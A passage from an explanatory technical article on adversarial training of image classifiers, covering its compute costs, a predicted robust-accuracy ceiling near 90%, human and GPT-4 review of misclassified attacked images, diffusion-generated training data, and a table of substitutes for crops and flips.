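- 20 for the ten attack steps, each with one forward pass and one gradient calculation
- 1 for the clean prediction that the attack needs
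- 2 for the loss on the clean and attacked images
- 4 for the update, which covers both sets of images

More data and bigger networks may not improve this recipe's results much further. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to more than 200 training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Three members of the team and a language model, GPT-4, then examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified, and couldn't reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them. Excluding those 727 images would raise the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Only three people judged the images, but the result suggests that some attacks at 8/255 change what the picture shows, so part of the remaining robust error isn't a failure of the network.

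A WideResNet-28-10 trained with Wang and colleagues' recipe reached 67.31% robust accuracy and 92.44% clean accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) raised these to 67.86% and 93.17% by also training the classifier on the diffusion model's internal representations of images. The number of generated images still mattered with this addition.

### What each substitute replaces

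The costs below are for training unless stated otherwise.

| Substitute | What it replaces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Variety and regularisation | A generator, millions of samples and, for the best results, several times more epochs |
| Extra photographs | Variety and regularisation | Collecting and labelling them |
| Early stopping | Some regularisation | A few held-out images; it can save computation |
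| Weight averaging | Some regularisation | A second copy of the parameters |
| Worst-of-ten training | Invariance to shifts and rotations | About six times the computation of ordinary training |
| Voting | Invariance to shifts and rotations | One extra pass per vote, each time the network is used |
| Equivariant layers | Invariance to the symmetry built into them | A different architecture |

The last three rows don't help a developer who removes crops in the belief that invariance weakens robustness. Each restores invariance, and worst-of-ten training creates far more of it than crops do. If the argument against augmentation is right, restoring invariance should lower L∞ or L2 robustness again. This developer has to accept more errors on shifted images and replace only the variety and regularisation that crops provided.

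Generated images suit that purpose best, but they don't completely separate variety from invariance. Objects appear in slightly different positions in them, as in real photographs, so a network trained on millions of them probably learns some shift invariance even without crops. Training one network with crops and one without, then running the grid search of Engstrom and colleagues on both, would measure how much.

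Generated images also take far more computation than crops and flips, which take almost none. Making 5 million candidate images at 20 steps each takes 100 million generator steps before the classifier's training begins, and going from 400 to 2,400 epochs multiplies the training computation by six. A team that can run all this can easily keep crops and flips too, so removing them would be worthwhile only if it improved robustness.
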